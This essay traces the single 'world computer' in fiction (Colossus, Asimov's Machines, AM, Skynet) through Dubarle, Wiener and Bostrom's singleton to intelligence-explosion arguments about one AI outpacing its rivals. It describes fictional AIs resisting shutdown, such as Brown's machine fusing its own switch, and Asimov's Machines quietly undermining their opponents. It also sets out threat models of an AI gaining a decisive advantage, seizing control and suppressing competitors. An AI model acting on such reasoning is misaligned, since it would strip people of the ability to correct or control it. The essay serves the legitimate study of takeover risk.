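# One Global AI or Many: From the Fictional World Computer to Modern AI Takeover Threat Models

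## The single world computer in fiction

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control of the world's future against human wishes, and people cannot regain it. Science-fiction writers imagined such takeovers long before engineers had anything that could cause one, and in the mid-twentieth century they often wrote about a single giant computer taking over. This world computer, one machine that comes to run or rule the whole planet, still influences how people imagine the danger. Researchers now also consider other possibilities, including many copies of one program, several AIs that bargain or fight with one another, and an economy that escapes human control with no AI in command of it. The story of Colossus is the best source for a reasonably exact account of the world computer to compare with these scenarios.

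The British novelist D. F. Jones published *Colossus* in 1966, and Joseph Sargent's film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, opened in 1970. In both, the scientist Charles Forbin has helped build what SF Encyclopedia's *Jones, D F* describes as a master computer for coordinating the defences of the western world. The computer sits under the Rocky Mountains, and the government has permanently given it control of the American nuclear arsenal, believing that a logical, unemotional machine that nobody can break into will keep the peace better than a president can. In the film, it also monitors electronic traffic worldwide through more than 100,000 sensors and communication devices. Forbin gives the press that figure in dialogue transcribed in Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a review of the film's fictional technology.

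Almost immediately, Colossus reports that a second system exists. The Soviet Union has built Guardian, a computer with the same job, and Colossus asks for a line to it. Both governments agree, the Americans partly because they hope to learn what the Soviet machine can do. The two computers begin with multiplication tables, reach calculus within the hour, and then continue in a language nobody can follow. When the alarmed leaders cut the line, each machine fires a nuclear missile at the other side's territory and refuses to intercept anything until the line is restored. In the film, Colossus gets the connection in time to stop the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys an oil field and a nearby town in Siberia. In the novel, the machines bring down both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

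From then on the two governments take orders from the computers, which have Guardian's designer killed as redundant, put Forbin under constant watch, and tell both militaries to turn their missiles on the countries that have not yet submitted. The computers need people for this because, as Sci-fi Interfaces notes, Colossus can launch its weapons but cannot aim them. A synthesised voice then introduces itself to the world as World Control. In the speech, which TCM's *The Forbin Project* quotes, it tells humanity to "Obey me and live or disobey me and die", and promises an end to famine, overpopulation and disease under its absolute authority. Forbin's colleagues have meanwhile been swapping the missiles' detonators for fakes. Colossus has known all along, and it sets off two warheads to deter further sabotage.

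In this story, Jones makes seven claims about what a takeover would look like, any of which could be true without the others.

1. *One machine*: a single computer does the ruling, and one could point to it on a map.
2. *One will*: everything that belongs to the ruling system acts on the same goals.
3. *No rival*: no government, army or other AI is strong enough to check it.
4. *Worldwide control*: its authority reaches every country.
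5. *Hostile or dictatorial purpose*: it wants people dead, or it wants them obedient.
6. *Sudden seizure*: control changes hands in one short episode, before people can organise a response.
7. *Permanence*: once it is in charge, nobody can remove it.

The first two are distinct but easy to confuse, because a reader of *Colossus* never has to separate them. A thousand computers in a hundred countries could all act on the same goals, and one large computer could run a dozen programs that work against each other. Much of the later theory depends on this distinction. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which requires no particular number of machines.

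### How other stories fit the picture

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" appeared in June 1950, sixteen years before Jones's novel, and already has computers in charge of the world. In 2052, four Machines each manage the economy of one great region. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, is worried because they have begun making small errors, such as a surplus of steel and a canal that is running late. He consults the robot psychologist Susan Calvin, who concludes that the errors are deliberate and that each one slightly reduces the influence of some opponent of the Machines. Asimov's robots obey a built-in law against harming human beings, which the Machines have extended to cover humanity as a whole. Since humanity would suffer without them, they protect themselves as gently as they can and tell nobody. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin finds it wonderful. The Machines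 mean well and have taken control without a seizure of power or bloodshed, but people will never again decide their own economic future.

Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954) is about a page long. Engineers link the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one circuit, and the first question put to the machine is whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies. When an engineer leaps to turn it off, a bolt of lightning strikes him down and fuses the switch shut. Brown never reveals the machine's goals, though the lightning suggests that they include staying on.

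In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the United States, Russia and China each build an underground computer to run a third world war that has become too complicated for human commanders. The computers wake up as one mind, which calls itself AM. It kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture, and has been torturing them for 109 years when the story opens. AM hates its makers for giving it a mind that it can use only to fight.

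The best-known example is Skynet, from James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984). Skynet is an American defence network that decides, in a fraction of a second, that all people are a threat, and starts a nuclear war to kill them. By 2029 a human resistance has almost defeated it, so Skynet sends an assassin into the past. The third film (2003) changes what Skynet is. The heroes look for a central computer to blow up, but discover that Skynet is software spread over ordinary computers across the planet, with no core that anyone could shut down.

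| | One machine | One will | No rival | Worldwide control | Hostile or dictatorial | Sudden | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | No, four | In effect | Yes | Yes, over the economy | No | No | Yes |
| "Answer" (1954) | Yes, once linked | Yes | Yes | Yes, and far beyond | Unclear | Yes | Implied |
| *Colossus* (1966) | Two, fused | Yes, once fused | Yes, once fused | Yes | Dictatorial | Yes | Yes, until the sequels |
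| AM (1967) | Several, fused | Yes, once fused | Yes, once fused | Yes | Hostile | Yes | Yes, so far |
| Skynet (1984) | Yes; in 2003, no | Yes | No, people resist | Nearly | Hostile | Yes | No |

Only Colossus and AM come close to a full row, and both do so through a merger. Colossus starts with a rival of roughly equal strength, the Soviet machine Guardian, and accounts of the film differ about what happens to it. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project (1970)*, an essay on a University of Southern California site, Colossus destroys Guardian and takes over its missiles. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* has the two computers in charge at the end "as a single entity", and TCM likewise describes them as becoming one new supercomputer. The second version fits the plot better, since the voice of World Control announces the fusion itself. Colossus would have to be the stronger machine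 to destroy Guardian, whereas a merger requires only that the two machines find more in common with each other than with their owners. A plot can't establish that real AI systems with different makers would come to terms so easily.

The machines' motives vary even more. AM acts from hatred, and Skynet from something like fear. Colossus does what its builders asked for. Its single purpose, according to Science Fiction Filmsite's *Colossus*, is to keep America and the planet safe from nuclear war, and the linked machines conclude that the world cannot be safe while humans control it. Sci-fi Interfaces calls the result a brutal dictator, but reasons that war has killed between 150 million and a billion people, so a machine that cares only about preventing war would accept a million deaths to end it. The review finds the real failure in Colossus's methods, because it punishes the Soviets for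 missing a deadline they were trying to meet and never explains itself to the people it claims to be saving. Of all these motives, Colossus's has aged best because it requires no malice, only a goal specified too narrowly and a machine with the means to pursue it.

Jones himself later abandoned the idea that the computer's rule would be permanent. The 1966 novel ends with Forbin vowing that he will never love his new master, followed by a doubtful "Never?" The film leaves its computer in charge and, according to SF Encyclopedia, likely to stay there. Jones's two sequels appeared in 1974 and 1977, and the second sequel opens with Colossus out of action and Martians arriving to take half the Earth's oxygen.

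### The governing machine of 1948

On 28 December 1948, before any of these stories appeared, *Le Monde* published an article that treated a computer government of the planet as a serious prospect. In "Vers la machine à gouverner" ("Towards the governing machine"), Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic, reviewed *Cybernetics*, the book in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had just laid out a science of control and communication common to animals and machines.

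The full French text, which the Grenoble collective Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021), begins with the new American calculators, which filled more than a hundred square metres. They worked out the path of a shell in thirty seconds, less time than the shell needed to land, while a skilled human calculator would take at least two days. Dubarle then turned from calculation to decision-making. Some machines already collected data and acted on forecasts, such as the predictors that aimed anti-aircraft guns at the place where a pilot under fire would probably be next. Large groups of people also show statistical regularities, in markets and in shifts of opinion. He reasoned that a machine might therefore combine figures on production and trade with what psychologists knew about the average person, and work out the most likely course of events and the most favourable decision.

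To make government fit this scheme, Dubarle borrowed John von Neumann's theory of games, the mathematics of choosing well when the result also depends on what other players choose. He treated politics as a game with many players and incomplete rules. A state that owned the governing machine would be the best-informed player in every part of the game and the one supreme coordinator of everyone's partial decisions. Anyone who played against it would have to cooperate with the plan or be ruined, and the state would not need to use force. Dubarle imagined the scheme with either many states or one government for the whole planet, and the single government seemed much simpler to him.

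Dubarle himself worried about the volume of information, and worried more that people change the rules of the human game while they are playing it. He pointed to the Gallup poll's failure to foresee President Truman's re-election a few weeks before. As far as he could judge, predictions would be stable only if the mass of players stayed ignorant enough for skilled ones to exploit, or had enough good will to leave the decisions to a privileged few. In either case, he foresaw a world state that would make Hobbes's Leviathan look like a pleasantry. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, points out that when Dubarle wrote, almost no computer worthy of the name existed anywhere, and France had none.

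Wiener replied to Dubarle in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), a book for general readers. He quoted Dubarle at length and admired him, but disagreed about where the danger lay. He thought the governing machine was far too crude to be feared as a ruler, since it could not show even a thousandth part of a human being's independent purpose. The real danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such machines to tighten their control over everyone else, or that leaders would govern by political techniques as narrow and indifferent as if a machine had devised them. He believed that something like this had already begun, because both sides in the Cold War were applying game theory to policy. As he saw it, game theory was a technique used by groups of men who had themselves become machine-like, and neither side had "a single machine which makes policy".

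Half of this reply was a judgement about the hardware of the day, and Wiener limited it to the present by writing that the machine's weakness had saved people from its dominance "so far". A few pages later he warns that a machine that cannot learn will carry out its instructions completely literally, like the monkey's paw in the W. W. Jacobs story, which grants a father's wish for money through his son's death. He adds that a machine that can learn may make decisions that its owners would not have made or would not accept. The other half of the reply does not depend on hardware. Wiener regarded armies, laboratories and corporations as machines of flesh and blood, and he thought that a person who served as a cog in one was, for practical purposes, part of a machine.

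Another tradition also gives the planet a single mind, but one that nobody owns or controls and that gives no orders. Writers on the "global brain", among them the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, compare humanity and its communication networks to a nervous system in which people and computers are the cells, messages are the signals, and whatever intelligence results belongs to the whole. The global brain is worldwide and, in a loose sense, single, but it lacks the world computer's other features, most obviously a will that could conflict with the wishes of the people who make it up.

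### Why one machine seemed natural

Writers of the 1950s and 1960s had good reason to picture one computer. There were very few, each filled a room, and more computing power meant a bigger machine, so the most powerful intelligence in the world would be the biggest machine. Writers also adapted the names of famous computers. Kurt Vonnegut based the name of EPICAC, the military computer in a story he published in 1950, on ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. Asimov named his own giant computer Multivac after UNIVAC, which he mistakenly thought meant a machine with a single vacuum tube. In story after story, Multivac directs the world's economy from a vault deep underground. Computers were still expensive in 1970. The Control Data Corporation lent the makers of *The Forbin Project* computers worth 4.8 million dollars, more than twice what the film cost to produce, and guards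 watched over them on the set at night.

The work that computers did also suggested a single central machine. Triclot quotes Louis Couffignal, who designed the first French calculating machines, as saying that such a machine would replace a whole office of human calculators, so arranging its parts was above all a problem in the scientific organisation of labour. An office has a head, so someone who thinks of a computer as a mechanised office can imagine it growing to the size of a ministry, and then of a world government, while keeping the same structure.

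The Cold War was another influence. In the late 1950s the United States Air Force began to run its air defence through SAGE, a network of radars and computers that fed NORAD, the continental command. In 1966, the year of Jones's novel, NORAD moved its operations into a bunker inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. A nuclear attack would leave one person only minutes to make a decision. It was a short step for a novelist to replace that person with a computer, and to imagine two computers because there were two opposing blocs. The real system was less centralised than the fictional one, with more than twenty SAGE centres, each with its own computers, connected by telephone lines. The USC essay, *Colossus: The Forbin Project (1970)*, notes that the film reached cinemas a few months after the first connection on ARPANET, the ancestor of the internet, joined a computer in Los Angeles to one at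 Stanford. By 2003 audiences had computers at home, and the writers of the third Terminator film could no longer expect them to believe in a Skynet housed in one place.

### Terms for present-day systems

Forbin can walk into Colossus. Its hardware, program and mind are all in one place, so "it" always refers to the same thing. With present-day AI, "it" is ambiguous, and distinguishing the possible meanings requires a few terms.

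Developers create a *model* through training. They pass a very large amount of text or other data through a network of simple calculations and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside it to improve its output. The final numbers are the *weights*. Nobody writes them by hand, and nobody can yet infer a system's aims from them with any confidence. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them like any other file and run the model wherever there are enough suitable chips. Destroying one building would have stopped Colossus, had anyone been able to reach it, but it would not stop a model whose weights are also stored elsewhere.

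An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own working memory. A company may run many instances of one model at once. They tend to respond alike because they share weights, but what one learns during its task stays with it unless something carries the information to the others, whereas Colossus had no such internal divisions.

An *agent* is a system that pursues a goal through many steps and chooses its own actions. It may run code or send messages, check the results, and try something else. A model is an agent when it has tools, a goal and a few hours to work on its own, but hardly one when it only answers a single question. Several instances that divide up a job may count as one agent or several, depending on how closely they work together.

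A system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. It doesn't have to hate anyone or even disobey. AM is misaligned, and so is Colossus, which followed the wording of its assignment but not the intent. Asimov's Machines are harder to classify because they serve human welfare, as their builders wanted, but by means their builders never approved.

*Takeover*, too, is a broader word than the old stories suggest. It means that AI systems gain control of the world's future against human wishes and that people cannot reverse this. It can involve any number of machines, take any length of time and happen for any reason. Skynet in *The Terminator* (1984) ultimately fails to take over, because the resistance wins. A government that uses obedient computers to oppress its population, as Wiener feared, is not an AI takeover either, because the government stays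 in control. Asimov's four Machines may well qualify, depending on whether their control can be against the wishes of people who don't know they have lost it.

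## Bostrom's singleton: one highest authority, not one machine

Bostrom used the word "singleton" for years before he had a definition that satisfied him. In an email of 22 November 1998, he wrote that he was still looking for a really good one, but that a singleton did not have to be a single mind (Bostrom, 1998). It could contain many independent minds, including human ones. He cared more about whether the world as a whole could avoid wasting its resources through competition. He left open what the resources were for, but one possibility he suggested was letting humans and their technologically enhanced successors pursue their own goals without coercion.

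In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) took the term "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, and applied it to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers would include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

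Both of these are abilities, so a singleton that never collects taxes still counts if it could start and nobody could stop it. Because it only has to be the highest authority, governments, companies and machines can still make their own decisions, as cities do within a country, provided that none of them can overrule or remove it.

### Which world orders count

Both a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship could be singletons. Life in them would be very different, but the definition requires only that one agency have the final decision, however it reaches it. Millions of people in a liberal democracy want incompatible things and still end up with one tax law, and a world republic would settle disagreements the same way on a larger scale.

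A superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than people in nearly every field, is a singleton only if nobody else is powerful enough to threaten its existence or thwart its plans. An AI that a coalition of states could switch off is not a singleton, even if it is the most intelligent thing on Earth.

Bostrom imagines that such a machine might enforce a few background conditions, perhaps only security, and leave everything else to the inhabitants, who would hardly notice it from day to day. It might encourage variety among them if that served its goals. It would still be a singleton because it could step in whenever something threatened its position. Asimov's four Machines are close to this, and their number doesn't matter if they act together.

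Two of Bostrom's cases have no ruler. One is a moral code that enforces itself. Such a code might tell its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can monitor each other well enough to catch cheats, anyone who stays outside loses trading partners and allies. Even a person who doesn't believe in the code then has a selfish reason to adopt it, and eventually everyone may do so. Bostrom counts a universal code as a singleton only if it is prescriptive enough that world society as a whole behaves in a coordinated, goal-directed way. A universal rule against lying, for example, could still leave states free to fight over territory.

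The other case is convergence, in which all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. Bostrom would then treat the values, together with everyone who holds them, as the agency. This is the weakest case on his list. Two people who both want to own the same house have the same goal in one sense, but they quarrel because of it. Convergence could produce a singleton only if the shared values concerned how the world should go, rather than who gets what, and people would probably still need some way to agree on a plan. Nobody would be protecting the arrangement from newcomers with different values, so it would be safe only as long as newcomers converged too.

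A government that rules every country on Earth is not a singleton if there are independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach, because it still has rivals. Bostrom also allows that the universe might contain many singletons, so far apart that nothing one of them did could affect another.

### How much of the world computer remains

The definition keeps two of the seven features outright.

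| Feature of the world computer | Does a singleton need it? |
|---|---|
| One machine | No. It could be a government, a moral code or any number of machines |
| One will | Only in the sense that the world acts on one set of final decisions |
| No rival | Yes, within the distance at which a rival could interfere |
| Worldwide control | Yes, over the major features of the world, and over any settlements in reach |
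| Hostile or dictatorial purpose | No. It could be democratic, and its goals could be good |
| Sudden seizure | No. It could form by agreement, or over centuries |
| Permanence | No, though Bostrom thinks it possible |

Colossus becomes a singleton when it fuses with Guardian. The two machines would also have formed a singleton without fusing if they had agreed on a binding way to settle their disputes. Skynet is not a singleton, because it still has human rivals.

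Whether a singleton has one will depends on what counts as a will. Ellison's AM, which hates people, has one in the ordinary sense. A universal moral code has no desires, and nobody decides what it will do next. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the singleton, describes the requirement as humanity behaving roughly like a coherent agent. We can test this by looking at the world's behaviour, without finding anyone in charge. On this reading, a singleton has one will if disputes are settled the same way everywhere and the settlements last.

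This is very different from the stories, where Forbin could plead with Colossus and a resistance fighter could at least hope to find its hardware. A universal code has nobody to plead with and no hardware to destroy, so a person who wanted to overturn it would have to change the behaviour of most of the people who follow it.

The concept is therefore too broad to describe a threat, and Bostrom writes that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A singleton is an AI takeover only if AI systems hold the highest authority against human wishes and people cannot remove them. A takeover also need not produce a singleton. Three AI systems could take control of the future from people, divide the planet between them and remain enemies, leaving the world with no highest authority.

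Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton is useful for readers who learned about machine takeover from films. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) warned that people whose sense of the future comes from fiction will tend to overrate whatever makes a good story. A sudden takeover by a hostile machine makes a very good story, but the definition also covers less dramatic cases, such as a set of global norms that slowly becomes binding.

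### The case for a singleton

All singletons can solve global coordination problems, and this ability interested Bostrom most. In such problems, each party acts sensibly from its own point of view, but together they produce a result that nobody wanted. In an arms race, a state that stops building weapons while others continue puts itself in danger, so no state stops, and all of them pay for weapons even if no war follows. Bostrom also feared a race to settle space. He relied on a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which colonists competing for new territory use up the resources that made it worth having.

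Bostrom set out his argument about evolution in the appendix to his 2002 paper. He supposes that minds can run as software, either as AI systems or as "uploads", human minds transferred to computers. Such minds could copy themselves almost instantly wherever they had the resources, so natural selection could move far faster among them than among people. Some would spend part of their resources on what Bostrom calls hobbies, activities they value but that earn them nothing. Others would put everything into growth and gradually own more of the world.

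The hobbyists' fate depends on how well property rights are enforced. With nearly perfect enforcement, they keep what they own, but their share of the whole shrinks. Without it, more efficient competitors take over their niche and the hobbyists die out. A society could protect them by taxing everyone else, but a society without the tax would outgrow it. The tax therefore works only if every society is subject to it, and Bostrom concludes that there may have to be just one independent agent at the highest level of organisation.

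Bostrom calls this reasoning a suggestive narrative, not a proof. Several independent societies could meet its last step by signing a treaty to tax the non-hobbyists. If they could reliably enforce it, Bostrom's later definition would allow them to count as a singleton. The argument therefore supports binding worldwide coordination but gives no reason to prefer a single ruler, let alone a single machine.

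His other example is extreme inequality. A state, an elite or one person might be first to obtain superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule), and might use it to harm everyone else or to take most of what there is. The winner could then become a singleton. Bostrom argues that a singleton formed beforehand might have shared the benefits more fairly. This reason depends on timing more than his others, because the aim is to create a highest authority before a worse one forms.

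In 2019 Bostrom returned to the subject with the vulnerable world hypothesis. His hypothesis is that some level of technology almost certainly destroys civilisation unless the world first gains much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Hanson's reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes the thought experiment behind it, in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery can be arranged to make a nuclear bomb. Governments might then try to ban nuclear physics or get rid of all the glass.

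The two capacities Bostrom asks for resemble the two powers of a singleton, and he presented the hypothesis as a new way to weigh the risks and benefits of a "unipolar world order". In 2006 he had described a singleton mainly as something that might solve serious problems. But if the world is vulnerable in this sense, the lack of effective global control could itself be fatal. The argument does not require AI, since the danger could come from a cheap enough weapon and the control from human police and institutions.

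### The case against, and the problem of permanence

Bostrom describes the main objection to a singleton as putting all the eggs in one basket. Individual states go bad too, but when a singleton does, it takes a whole civilisation with it.

The objection is strongest in light of how bad governments have ended. A state with a ruinous economic system falls behind its competitors. Its people emigrate, or see that life is better elsewhere and demand reform. Foreign science and technology enter the country. Other states may intervene or invade. All of these corrections depend on societies outside the state, and a bad singleton would have none outside it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies within itself to reduce the hazard. That would help against honest mistakes but do little against a singleton that is already bad, since it would have no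 reason to preserve the alternatives.

He adds two smaller disadvantages. Some singletons would need extra layers of bureaucracy, which might or might not waste more than the world saved through coordination. Trying to create one could also be dangerous, especially if one nation used force while others could still resist. He notes that trying to prevent one could have drawbacks and risks too.

Permanence makes all of this much worse. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover, while one that could never fall would be an existential disaster. The economist Bryan Caplan has gone further, suggesting that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

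The 2002 paper describes several ways a bad world order could arise and last. An upload might enhance itself until nobody could compete with it and then prevent others from uploading. A badly programmed superintelligence might take over and carry out faulty goals. An intolerant world government might become stable, perhaps because a small group controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. A religious or ecological movement might come to dominate the world and stop technological progress for good. Only in the second scenario does a badly programmed AI take power for itself. Bostrom thought the first three had substantial probability as a group.

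Any of them would depend on technology to last. Bostrom says that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" because surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might let it suppress all internal challenges before they grew. Decades earlier, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau made a similar observation about human conquerors. He argued that ancient empires could not complete the conquest of the world or hold on to it, but that modern weapons, transport and communications make both technically possible.

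The word "might" matters because a singleton need not be permanent, even though the definition requires it to be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could have that ability today and lose it in a century, through decay or a split among those who run it. A democratic world republic could also vote to dissolve itself. A singleton is permanent only if its means of control keep working indefinitely and whoever holds them never wants to give them up. This is easier to believe of a machine with fixed goals than of any human government, which is one reason permanence has stayed so closely associated with AI.

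### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. In 2006 he called this an open question but thought it "more likely true than not".

Bostrom first points to a historical trend. People moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added regional alliances and international bodies. If the trend continues, it ends with one organisation for everybody. Technology may help it along, since better surveillance, reliable lie detection, faster communication and AI would make a large order easier to run. A single agency could also gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and stop others from catching up. People might also come to want a singleton, especially after a catastrophe, just as the League of Nations and the United Nations were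 each founded after a world war.

Bostrom himself acknowledges that widespread cryptography would make it harder to form a singleton that relied on strong central control, and that people who thought the disadvantages too great might organise to resist one. The historical trend is also less regular than it appears from his list. The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up. The trend towards larger units, from bands to alliances, could also stop at a handful of rival blocs.

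The hypothesis has no deadline and covers every kind of singleton on Bostrom's list, so a world republic formed in the year 3000 would confirm it. People who quote "more likely than not" as his estimate that one AI will rule the world therefore misread him, because a singleton of some kind is at least as likely as a singleton of any particular kind.

### How the word came to mean one AI

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) kept the broad definition. Its examples of a singleton include a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI, a set of global norms with effective enforcement, and an alien overlord. Bostrom added that a singleton might strictly limit its own power, for example by doing nothing except enforcing certain international rules. The book's main argument, however, concerned only the dominant AI.

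An argument map of *Superintelligence* lays out the steps. The first superintelligence might obtain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely, and could then form a singleton. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so nobody can assume that this AI would share human values. The world's highest authority would then be one artificial agent with its own goals, which is much like the world computer of fiction.

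Bostrom had to explain why an AI would use such a lead when people have hesitated to use theirs. The United States, for example, was the only country with atomic bombs for several years after 1945 and did not conquer the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom's answer is that many of the considerations that hold people back would not apply to an artificial system. Most people would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might not be so cautious.

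The book also makes a less familiar argument that having no opponents matters more than intelligence, and that humanity's main handicap is therefore being divided. *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on the book, describes this argument and uses "singleton" to mean something that is internally coordinated and has no opponents. Bostrom argues that if such a singleton were also patient and careful about existential risks, human intelligence would be enough for it to use the resources of space, which would provide at least 10^85 computational operations, or about 10^58 emulated human lives.

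Later writers mostly focused on AI as the route to a singleton. In *Singleton*, an entry in LessWrong's reference pages, Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues still list a world government as an alternative, but also mention that a singleton might obliterate civilisation on coming to power. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on Benjamin Ross Hoffman's website, assumes that an intelligence that does not act as though it had consistent preferences is either irrelevant or a resource for one that does. That assumption leaves little room for a world order made of shared norms.

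The same discussions also made two other terms common: *unipolar*, for an outcome in which one agent holds decisive power, and *multipolar*, for one in which several independent agents do. *Superintelligence 17*, the reading group's summary of Bostrom's eleventh chapter, defines a multipolar scenario more loosely, as one in which no single agent takes over the world. Raemon and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, write "no single AI or agent". This looser definition covers both the present day and a future in which several AI systems have taken over together, so a scenario can be called "multipolar" whether or not people are still in control.

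*Superintelligence 17* notes that analysing a multipolar world requires knowing how the agents interact as well as what each of them wants. Bostrom gave such worlds relatively little space, but the summary cautions that this probably does not reflect a wider consensus that a singleton is more likely. It names Hanson as perhaps the loudest supporter of the opposite view.

A multipolar world might not stay multipolar. A blog summary of the same chapter, Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), describes how a second technological transition could give one superintelligence the decisive advantage that nobody gained in the first. The chapter also considers unification by treaty, which would leave several agents in existence, each perhaps with its own hardware and goals, but all under one final authority.

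The narrower meaning had become common enough for *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) to use "the Singleton" as a name for the AI itself. The essay describes an AI that cripples its rivals and can then do what it likes with the world, and perhaps the universe. If its goals match those of a reasonably selfless person or of humanity as a whole, the future probably has value. If it is misaligned, the best outcome is that it turns everything into something worthless, and the worst involves suffering on an enormous scale. The essay observes that in some sense this makes the problem very simple, since everything depends on aligning one system. It also assumes that the leading AI can cripple competitors only slightly behind it.

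## Could one AI get so far ahead that it has no rivals?

An AI with a small lead could cripple its competitors if that lead became large before they caught up. The usual explanation of how this might happen is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. The argument from an intelligence explosion to a world with one AI in charge has five premises.

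1. *Self-improvement*: AI can do the work of improving AI.
2. *Compounding*: the gains from one round of improvement help to produce the next.
3. *Pulling away*: one project's gains compound faster than its rivals can catch up.
4. *Power*: the leading AI can turn greater ability into control over the world.
5. *Suppression*: it uses that control to stop its rivals.

An AI that got far ahead of its rivals and could turn its ability into power would have a decisive strategic advantage. It would become a singleton only if it also used that advantage against everyone who might challenge it. Hanson, who debated the subject with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, accepts that machines will probably surpass people at nearly all mental tasks, but he doubts that one project would get far ahead of the others.

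### Can AI improve AI, and do the gains compound?

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave the argument its classic form a year before Jones published *Colossus*. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

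Good was comparing machines with people, however, not with one another. If ten laboratories built ultraintelligent machines in the same year, all ten could take part in his explosion. His argument therefore supports the idea that machines could improve themselves and that the gains would compound, but not the idea that one machine would win.

Good also required more ability than an intelligence explosion would need. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that an AI could be excellent at computer science but poor at charming people. He would expect an explosion, if one is possible at all, by the time an AI could do the work of a very fast John von Neumann pursuing many lines of research at once, and probably well before that.

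Whether the process speeds up or dies away depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Yudkowsky introduces this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called *k*. The reaction fades if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released late. If all the neutrons had been released immediately and *k* had been the same, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

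Yudkowsky uses *k* to separate three views about what an AI gains from working to improve itself, without claiming that minds behave like uranium.

If *k* is below 1, the explosion dies out. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so an AI that puts in work *w* might gain only log(*w*). If it reinvests that gain, it gets log(*w* + log(*w*)). If *w* is 1,000 and the logarithms are natural, the gain is 6.908 in the first round and 6.915 in the second, and further rounds barely increase it.

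If *k* is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of all progress in computer science, just as no one person does now. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. Growth could still be much faster than it is today, and Hanson has predicted a world economy that doubles in between a month and a year.

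When *k* is well above 1, an AI improves quickly by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing more computing power. It doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky favours the last view, largely because of human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence apparently did not become drastically harder to improve as it increased. An AI could also use its discoveries to enlarge its own brain, which people could never do. The evolutionary record is decent evidence against a very steep rise in difficulty. It is much weaker evidence about the speed of AI research, because engineers work differently from natural selection and may get stuck at different points.

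*Utopia in the Fog* argues the opposite. It cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on a general trend of diminishing returns to research, and results in complexity theory that suggest problem-solving gets rapidly harder to improve. It concludes that a decisive advantage in thinking ability would take a very long time to gain, if anyone could gain it at all.

Diminishing returns don't prevent acceleration if research effort grows fast enough, a point that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) relies on. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the paper estimates that the total cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. It divides the improvement in the best models into three parts. Each year, developers were using about 4.5 times as much computing power for notable training runs, needed about a third as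 much to reach a given level of performance, and gained roughly another factor of three from improvements made after the main training. Together these had about the same effect as increasing training compute more than thirtyfold every year.

Those trends come from a period when the industry spent more each year, so they don't show how quickly an AI would improve if it had only its own work to reinvest. Developers may have been buying steady progress with exponentially growing budgets, which would suggest that each unit of effort was yielding less.

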